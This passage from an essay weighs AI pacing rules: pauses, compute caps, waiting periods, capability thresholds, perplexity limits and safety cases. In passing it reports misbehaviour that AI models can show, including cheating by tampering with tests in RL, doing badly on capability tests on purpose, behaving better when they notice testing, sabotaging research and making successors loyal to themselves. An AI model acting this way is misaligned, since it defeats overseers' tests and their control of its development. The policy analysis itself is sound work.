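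"Early" here means early in a scenario that begins with an AI that can already do all of software engineering. Someone who wants to pause before that point needs another reason, such as Lifland's hope of using the time to negotiate with China.

Under a rule that caps the hazard, the lab develops normally until the hazard reaches the limit, at about month 13, and then slows just enough to stay there, moving the freed compute to safety. With Gan's standard assumptions, this uses the same year of delay as the safety pause but cuts the risk by only 10.5 points instead of 54.8. If safety research triples in productivity as models improve, the cap does better than the pause, cutting the risk by 65.0 points instead of 55.3, because much of the learning happens late. But if safety research is only half as productive as assumed, the cap raises the risk by 20.8 points, because the lab spends months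 advancing slowly with dangerous models while learning too little to make them safe.

That makes a late slowdown something of a gamble on safety research going well. Gan tried ten versions of how safety research might work. The safety pause reduced the risk in all ten, by 21 to 68 points, while the cap did anything from raising it by 24 points to lowering it by 74. The cap also requires someone to measure the hazard accurately, which is harder than noticing that a model has attacked another company.

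Waiting periods, which make companies do research with older models, have a related weakness. Lifland estimates that the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. He estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about four weeks if companies kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. Gan's version, with a 21-month lag, causes a delay of up to a year but reduces the risk by only 6.8 points. Most of the extra time comes near the end, when each month with the current model carries the most risk.

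Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, gives another reason to pause earlier in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). AI may help people cause a biological catastrophe, and defences may not improve fast enough to compensate. If so, a year's pause with stronger models carries more risk of misuse than a year's pause with weaker ones. Gan's model covers only loss of control, so this risk would be a further drawback of waiting.

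### Who does the research

The strongest argument for a late pause is that AI models would do the safety research. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow to solve a hard version of the alignment problem without a very long pause, and he makes safe automated alignment research the main purpose of slowing down. For that to work, a pause would have to leave researchers with enough compute and with models capable enough to help. If he is right about what the best models can do, they would also be the best safety researchers, and a pause that kept everyone inside the companies from using them would end their contribution.

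Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would use the time very differently. As Carlsmith describes their view, even the smartest people alive are not smart enough to solve alignment, so a pause should last until people have found ways to enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith expects the biological routes to take more than a decade, including the time the enhanced people would then need for their research. On this plan, the first year of a pause adds hardly any safety unless more years follow.

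In an online discussion of how to use a pause, one participant argued that good management matters much more than length. They would rather have a one-year pause under a trusted safety researcher than a three-year pause under the average head of an AI company. They expected AI to do most of the safety research, so the speed of that research would depend on which models the managers dared to use and how well people understood the results. Good managers would use the most capable model they could trust, watch it closely for sabotage, and move to a stronger one as safety research allowed. The participant thought this could make research more than ten times as fast as under bad managers, and that making a pause ten times as long would be far harder politically.

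The participant illustrated the choice with three successive models. The first makes research ten times as fast and carries a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe a year, and the other two are faster but more dangerous. Suppose the problem needs 40 years' worth of research at the ordinary human pace:

| Speed-up from the model | Risk per year | Time needed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.2% | 4 years | 0.8% |
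| 20 times | 1% | 2 years | 2% |
| 40 times | 5% | 1 year | 5% |

Judging by these invented numbers, length seems to matter more than the participant allowed. Managers with four years can use the safest model and finish with less than a sixth of the risk they would run in a one-year pause. If politicians will agree to only one year, even good managers must choose among worse options. The participant's main point still holds, because a badly run pause could waste all four years.

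Others in the discussion doubted that models would be both helpful and safe enough. One guessed that AI would become a serious danger before it could make the relevant research even twice as fast. The participant replied that models' research skills were improving faster than their behaviour was getting worse, but admitted that tests of alignment are poor and that models might start reasoning in ways people can't read. Another thought that everybody would die soon after any pause of fixed length, in which case a three-year pause is worth three times as much as a one-year pause, whoever is in charge.

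There is plenty of evidence that models speed up AI research in general, but it does not directly show how much they speed up safety research. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, for example, concerns capabilities. A model that writes code and runs experiments should help with both kinds of research, though it is easier to check whether a training method improves a test score than whether it has made a model honest.

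The checking could become the bottleneck. Suppose models take over 80 percent of the work in a safety project and do it ten times as fast, while people do the other 20 percent at their old speed. The project then takes 28 percent of its former time (0.2 + 0.8/10), so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast models could make it only five times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require people to do less than a tenth of the work, so they would have to trust the models with much of the judgement.

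### Methods that outlast the newest model

A separate objection is that safety research shouldn't need the newest models at all. Another contributor argued that if a method has to be tried on each new model, it probably won't work on models far stronger than the next one. They wanted researchers to use a pause to find principles that would hold for any future system, or would at least make it reliably clear when they no longer gave protection. They compared this to designing an aircraft research programme in 1930 that could never cause a death, knowing that many relevant facts were still undiscovered. Small experiments with weak models would be an important test of such principles.

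The supporter of good management replied that research without the newest models might be like trying to improve a modern jet engine by studying only propeller planes. If a method has, say, a 25 percent chance of failing with each new generation of models, researchers who can't test it on the newest one lose a quarter of the expected value of their work.

The same figure also partly supports the other side, because a method with a 75 percent chance of surviving each generation has only a 32 percent chance of surviving four (0.75^4). Testing lets researchers discover a failure but doesn't give them a replacement, and they may discover the failure only after the dangerous model exists. The first contributor could accept continual testing if someone could explain why the chance of failure would shrink towards zero.

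In Gan's terms, they disagree about how much early knowledge is worth later. If half of that knowledge is lost over the period, learn-then-replay needs safety research to be 1.07 times as productive as Gan assumes, instead of 0.69 times, so the policy would fail even if Gan's assumption were right. Researchers could learn something about this without a pause by recording how many methods that worked on older models still work on each new one. The results would be some evidence, but they would not settle what happens with models far beyond today's.

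### When another year is too many

Even a pause that works perfectly does harm, because people die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured and civilisation remains exposed to dangers such as nuclear war. Carlsmith puts these deaths at about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year, and the annual chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent. He concludes that even if safe superintelligence removed both dangers, another year's delay would be worth it as long as it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

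Carlsmith was responding partly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered only the interests of people alive today and found that they should usually want a delay of a few years at most. Bostrom's result holds even if the starting risk is 99 percent, because it depends on how fast the risk falls. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's 2.5 percent estimate of the yearly risk of death is too high and that future generations deserve much more weight. But he agrees that the speed of safety progress matters, and he criticises campaigners who would continue a pause until there was something like a formal proof of safety, without asking how much each further year was achieving.

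Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of when a pause would fail this test. If the freed compute goes to safety research and that research is as productive as Gan assumes, the first year cuts the risk by 60 percentage points, the second by 12, the third by 1.4 and the fourth by less than 0.2. If each year must cut the risk by at least a full percentage point, the strict end of Carlsmith's range, the pause should last about three years. If safety research is only a quarter as productive, the first year cuts the risk by 19 points, but each further year still cuts it by at least a point until about the eighth.

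Amodei and Lifland may therefore disagree about what an extra year or two could achieve largely because they disagree about productivity. They also have different targets. Even at the lower productivity, two years would roughly halve the risk, from 75 to 39 percent, but that is still far above the very small risk Lifland wants.

In these calculations, each later year removes less danger because less remains, even though researchers keep learning at the same rate. Carlsmith expects learning to slow too, once researchers have made the easier discoveries, so later years might achieve even less. He was writing in March 2026, before the summer's break-ins gave researchers new failures to study. He prefers restraint at each stage of development to a single long pause, with a fresh decision each time about whether further delay still reduces the risk enough to justify its downsides.

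## Rules that direct a pause's resources to safety

A government could order companies to use the chips that a pause frees up for safety research. It would then have to check that they complied, which is difficult because much of the research that makes models safer also makes them more capable.

### Research with two uses

Suppose a team at an AI company finds a quick way to spot RL tasks that reward cheating. A model trained on the repaired tasks becomes both more honest and a better programmer, because it earns points only by solving the problem and not by tampering with tests. The company could truthfully call the project safety research or capabilities work. Much RL could be described either way. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that RL teaches models to write code and solve science problems as well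 as to be honest and harmless.

To classify the project, an inspector would have to know how much the company stood to gain from it, and the company would know that far better. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests a rule that doesn't depend on what the research is for. Companies would reserve a share of their compute for safety research and publish what they did with it, including the code. A company could still use this compute to look for a better training algorithm, but it would pay the whole cost of the search and its competitors would get the algorithm for free. Inspectors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

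Safety research meant for publication may be less relevant to the models a company uses. Publishing experiments on the company's newest algorithms and production code would reveal those too, so the company would prefer researchers to use something older or simpler. A monitoring method that works on the simpler system might then fail on the real one. Foreign competitors could also read the results, and the group would extend publication from safety research to all AI research only under an international agreement.

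As a compromise, the group proposes starting small. Companies would first reserve about 5 percent of their compute for safety, a small enough share that the rule would do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities. They would publish all results and most code, with exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to keep more secret, and the auditors would see the full records and make sure that any advance in capabilities was made public. If this advanced safety without advancing capabilities much, the government would raise the share to about 25 percent. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to safety nonprofits, which would help researchers who now struggle to get enough.

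The group also considers letting companies keep the research secret. Auditors would confirm that it was about safety and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capabilities insights in its own models. The government would adjust the required share accordingly. This would keep the research relevant, but it would require the judgements that publication is meant to avoid.

### Minimum shares and caps

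In the AI Futures Project's fuller version, companies would use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities about as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on them, so the rule would in effect allow about 10 percent.

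At the invented lab, this would cut capabilities research's share from 50% to 5%. Of the 45 percentage points freed, 25 would go to customers and 20 to safety research, which would then have five times its old share. The lab would also keep earning money, whereas Gan's learn-then-replay policy gives customers nothing for 30 months.

A cap on capabilities research is simpler, but it doesn't determine where the rest of the compute goes. Dean and Larsen propose a cap of 15 percent and estimate that, if it began in January 2027, it would delay the period of very rapid AI self-improvement by a year. In their worked example, which uses a 20 percent cap, the company frees 46 percentage points of its compute. Of these, 32 go to customers, 7 to filters against misuse, and 7 to research with little effect on capabilities. That research rises from 4 to 11 percent of compute, less than half the 25 percent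 minimum.

Dean and Larsen count mixed research, which improves both safety and capabilities, as capabilities work. This makes it harder to disguise capabilities work, but it could discourage useful safety work. The team that repairs faulty RL tasks would use up part of the company's 15 percent, which the company might prefer to use for a more profitable project. A minimum for published safety research has the opposite weakness, since it gives credit for mixed projects however much they improve capabilities. Gan finds that committing to fixed shares early does little harm unless safety work also advances capability, so the effect of such rules depends heavily on how much research is mixed.

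To enforce the cap, companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. Each report would also describe about 30 supposedly non-capabilities projects, chosen at random by the company, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities, a given report would have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one capabilities project. If the true share were 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent, though a company that continued for months would almost certainly have to describe one. Readers would still have to recognise it as capabilities work from the company's own description.

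Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to withstand companies that want to cheat. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities might really be using 21 percent. The evasions that worry them most include doing research on other companies' chips and mislabeling capabilities work. They think both could happen without any intent to deceive, because staff under a cap will naturally give borderline projects the more convenient label. To make executives careful, they want the figures to appear in financial disclosures, where a false statement brings legal liability.

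Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says rules of this kind are popular because compute is easy to measure, but he thinks they are also fairly easy to game. A company might not need to cheat, because a fixed percentage of a growing total allows more research every month. If total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, then in a little over ten months 15 percent of it will amount to as many chips as 50 percent does now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a cap that avoids this problem, such as 10 percent of what the company was spending on compute at the end of 2026. Even under such a cap, better algorithms would let the company do more research with the same chips.

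A limit on the size of single training runs may also miss many models. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer. A ban on runs above 10^26 would therefore have allowed most of that year's Claude releases. Plan S sets its limit a hundred times lower.

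### How much time a waiting period buys

Waiting periods limit how soon companies can use a new model to develop the next one. Amodei wants Congress to begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days and would let an expert agency lengthen it substantially. He aims to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds its own, without people intervening or understanding what is happening.

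Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much two such waits would delay two milestones:

| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |

The estimates for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every model improvement, however small, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. The estimates for the 14-day wait assume that the rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. All the figures are medians, and the range of possible outcomes is wide.

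The waits would delay full automation by only about the length of one waiting period, even though companies would go through several. Research continues with the older model during each wait, so a company loses only the extra work the new model would have done. Suppose a new model would make research 10 percent faster. In a 75-day wait, the company does what it could have done in about 68 days with the new model, so it loses about a week. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company would lose more than five weeks in the same wait.

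A waiting period therefore has little effect while AI helps research only modestly, and a much larger effect once each model greatly speeds up work on the next. The AI Futures Project hopes this will appeal to sceptics, since anyone who doubts that AI will ever speed up research very much should expect the rule to have little effect. The rule would also delay the point at which a model can sabotage research or make the next model loyal to itself.

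A waiting period doesn't by itself move any chips or staff to safety. Anthropic's 14-day version does give safety researchers an advantage, because they can use a new model during the wait and capabilities researchers can't. But someone has to separate the two kinds of research for this exemption to work, and Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic does this itself. The AI Futures Project would like a safety exemption but would drop it if companies abused it. One option is to let new models help only with safety research in the published share.

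The definition of a new model is another weak point. Amodei's rule would cover a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could give its research staff a series of small upgrades, none of them significant alone, and end up with a much better assistant without having to wait. Lifland's estimates exclude this possibility by assuming that every upgrade counts as a new model.

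Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has argued for blocking internal deployment instead of reallocating compute. Lifland and Dean (2026) reply in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that compute caps are about as good or slightly better, but that combining the two would be best if politically feasible. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period before deployment has more effect later. They also consider a freeze, which bars models above a fixed level of capability from AI research. Westover suggests a similar ban on the research use of any model made after January 2026. This ban would remain in effect during a full halt in training, whereas a waiting period would expire as the newest models aged.

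### Rules that start at a threshold

Shares, caps and waiting periods apply whether or not anyone has seen a sign of danger. Amodei also wants a rule that applies only when models reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. The government could then block their training or deployment. Officials would have to follow a set procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

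This rule would turn the companies' voluntary promises to pause into law. A company that reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready would have to assign people to the missing safeguards before it could continue. That exit condition would move effort to safety, but only to the work the safeguards required, and research on models below the threshold could continue. Lifland supports giving the government this power, although he thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still trust the government more than companies to weigh the risks and benefits of the companies' own work.

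Much would depend on the companies' own accounts of their models. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments as well as independent testing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says he can't see how to specify a risk report that a company couldn't easily game. He says Anthropic already has one safety document that it wrote to comply with California's law and a separate policy that it actually uses. A company could also train a model to do badly on capability tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on similar tasks and checking the company's research records.

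The Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy research group, would set thresholds for research activities instead of models. The government would first determine which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks, and how far they could go before the danger became too great. A company that exceeded a threshold would have an incentive to move compute and staff away from that activity. It could use them to spread the benefits of existing AI, by serving customers and developing new applications, or to make further automation safer. The safety work could include protecting society, for instance against cyberattacks, as well as improving the models themselves.

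This rule comes closest to a triggered pause that specifies where the freed resources should go. It would stop only the risky activity, and IFP expects that AI might still improve much faster than it does today. But a company could apparently comply by using all the freed resources to serve paying customers, which Gan's model suggests would reduce the risk much less than safety research would. IFP leaves open whether the government should try to influence how companies use these resources.

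IFP hasn't set the thresholds either, and the evidence for a threshold based on the speed of progress is mixed. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models improving along a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests found no recent speed-up as of August 2026. If the law had required companies to shift resources when progress accelerated, Anthropic's results might have triggered the requirement, but Epoch AI's would not have. IFP's more immediate recommendations concern measurement, such as requiring companies to disclose more and giving the government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year. IFP hopes that people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on what to do if a threshold is crossed.

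### A limit on how well models predict text

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would move each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining.

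A pretrained model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is e^loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a floor that companies would not go below until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

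The milestone clearly connects the proposal to safety, because a company would have to make progress in interpretability and monitoring before it could pretrain a better model. Limiting perplexity also has an advantage over limiting compute, because perplexity reflects better pretraining methods as well as more chips. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained useful while many tests of AI have become obsolete.

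Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures in return, but he thinks loss is a poor basis for a limit. His main evidence is that RL can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
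|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A floor of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. OpenAI's own graph supports Kaplan's point. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that the graph shows similar perplexity for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. OpenAI could therefore have made most of its progress in that period without getting much below GPT-4's perplexity. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would have more effect now than then.

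Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more RL, in which badly designed tasks can teach models to cheat for higher scores. If he is right, the limit could send resources to the stage of training that produced some of the worst recent behaviour. He also offers some evidence that larger-scale pretraining may help with alignment. In Anthropic's automated tests, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But larger models are also better at noticing when they are being tested, as Kaplan concedes, which may partly explain their lower scores.

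Companies could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a model could surely be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. A company could leave something similar out of training, which would worsen the model's perplexity without making it much less useful. Pachocki himself acknowledged that perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, that it doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, and that nobody knows how low it can go.

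Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would be good, though less good than other ways of pacing, and that it could be part of a larger set of rules. Kaplan would prefer to combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors, and a waiting period. Anthropic has already adopted versions of the last two. His list covers RL much better than perplexity does, but it's harder to turn into a single number that every company could agree not to exceed.

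### The argument over safety cases

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project thought the ideal rule would build on safety cases. Outside assessors would estimate the total risk from everything a company was doing, and the company would have to keep that risk below a limit, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

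Such a rule would reward anything that made catastrophe less likely. If staff caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, the company could lower its estimated risk by withdrawing the model, which is a better response than developing the next one more slowly. The company might also choose a safer training method that was ten times less efficient. The delay would also tend to come late, when the group thinks time is most valuable.

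On 30 November, the group published Westover's argument against using safety cases to pace AI now. He mainly objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to argue convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them for approval. He expects that auditors would often give it, and that companies would then carry on much as before, with official approval.

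Westover also argues that the rule would fail even with perfect auditors. Suppose they could always tell whether deploying a given model would cause direct harm. They could block every dangerous deployment, but a foreign government might still steal the company's algorithms and build the dangerous model itself. And if companies slowed down only when they came close to danger, they might not be able to stop in time. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge.

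A company that promises to stop later is less convincing to other countries than one that has already slowed down. Westover worries that the eventual pause would come too suddenly for governments to negotiate. Companies might also avoid testing models on tasks where the models could behave badly, because a bad result might count against the company. He also mentions the opposite danger, that auditors might hold a company back so long that an adversary overtakes it.

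This is less of a reversal than it seems. In August the group had warned that companies would pressure risk assessors and that a government could misuse the system. It put risk limits last among its four options because they needed the most preparation. The limits it described also covered all of a company's work, while Westover mostly criticizes rules that only block particular models. He still wants researchers to develop a science of risk assessment. But he thinks AI is advancing too fast to wait for that science, and that the Hugging Face break-in and recent security failures already show that developing AI at full speed is unsafe.

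The group would give up the pressure to finish safety work. A company whose safety case fails has to improve its safeguards before it can go on, but a company under a compute cap can just serve more customers. Westover wants companies to work on security and alignment during his stopgap, but the caps and bans he lists don't require it. Pairing them with the group's minimum for published safety research would partly fix this.

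### Comparing the rules

| Rule | What goes to safety | What keeps running | How a company might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and published safety research | 25 percent of compute | 5 percent for capabilities | Doing capabilities work in the safety share, buying useful data |
| Cap on capabilities compute | No fixed amount | Research within the cap | Mislabelling projects, using other companies' chips |
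| Waiting period | No fixed amount, but safety staff may get new models first | Training, and research with older models | Upgrading models in small steps, calling research safety work |
| Blocking models at a capability threshold | Whatever the missing safeguards require | Work on models below the threshold | Making models do badly on tests, writing persuasive reports |
| IFP's thresholds for research | Some or none of what is freed | Less risky AI research | Moving everything to customers |
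| Perplexity limit with a safety milestone | Whatever the milestone requires | RL, inference and research on better methods | Manipulating the measure, relying on RL |
| Safety cases | Whatever the auditors demand | Anything the auditors approve | Putting pressure on the auditors |

Of these rules, only the minimum share guarantees safety research a particular amount of compute, but it doesn't control what staff work on. A company could meet a 25 percent minimum by having a few researchers run enormous experiments while its best engineers worked on capabilities with the permitted 5 percent. Rules with a safety milestone are better at moving staff to safety work, because the company has to solve a problem to get what it wants, but they depend on somebody choosing the right milestone and judging honestly whether the company has met it.

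Leicht thinks governments should prepare resource limits, safety requirements and direct limits on the speed of progress, and use all three in sequence. This makes sense because they fail in different ways. A company that evades a compute cap by inventing better algorithms would still face a limit on its models' capabilities, and reserving a minimum share of resources for safety research would protect that research while auditors learnt how to judge a safety case.

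Any such law would struggle to pass the US Congress. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House from January 2027, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If they all supported a bill, they would need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding limits, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republicans in the House. 80,000 Hours thinks enough members might vote for a narrower demand, such as requiring companies to protect their model weights from theft before training more powerful models. That would be a pause with an exit condition, but most of the work would be on security and little on alignment.

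Leicht worries that if nobody has a better rule ready, frightened politicians will impose blunt measures. They might shut down a company or two, ban new models, or order companies to use all their compute to serve customers, which would leave none for safety research.
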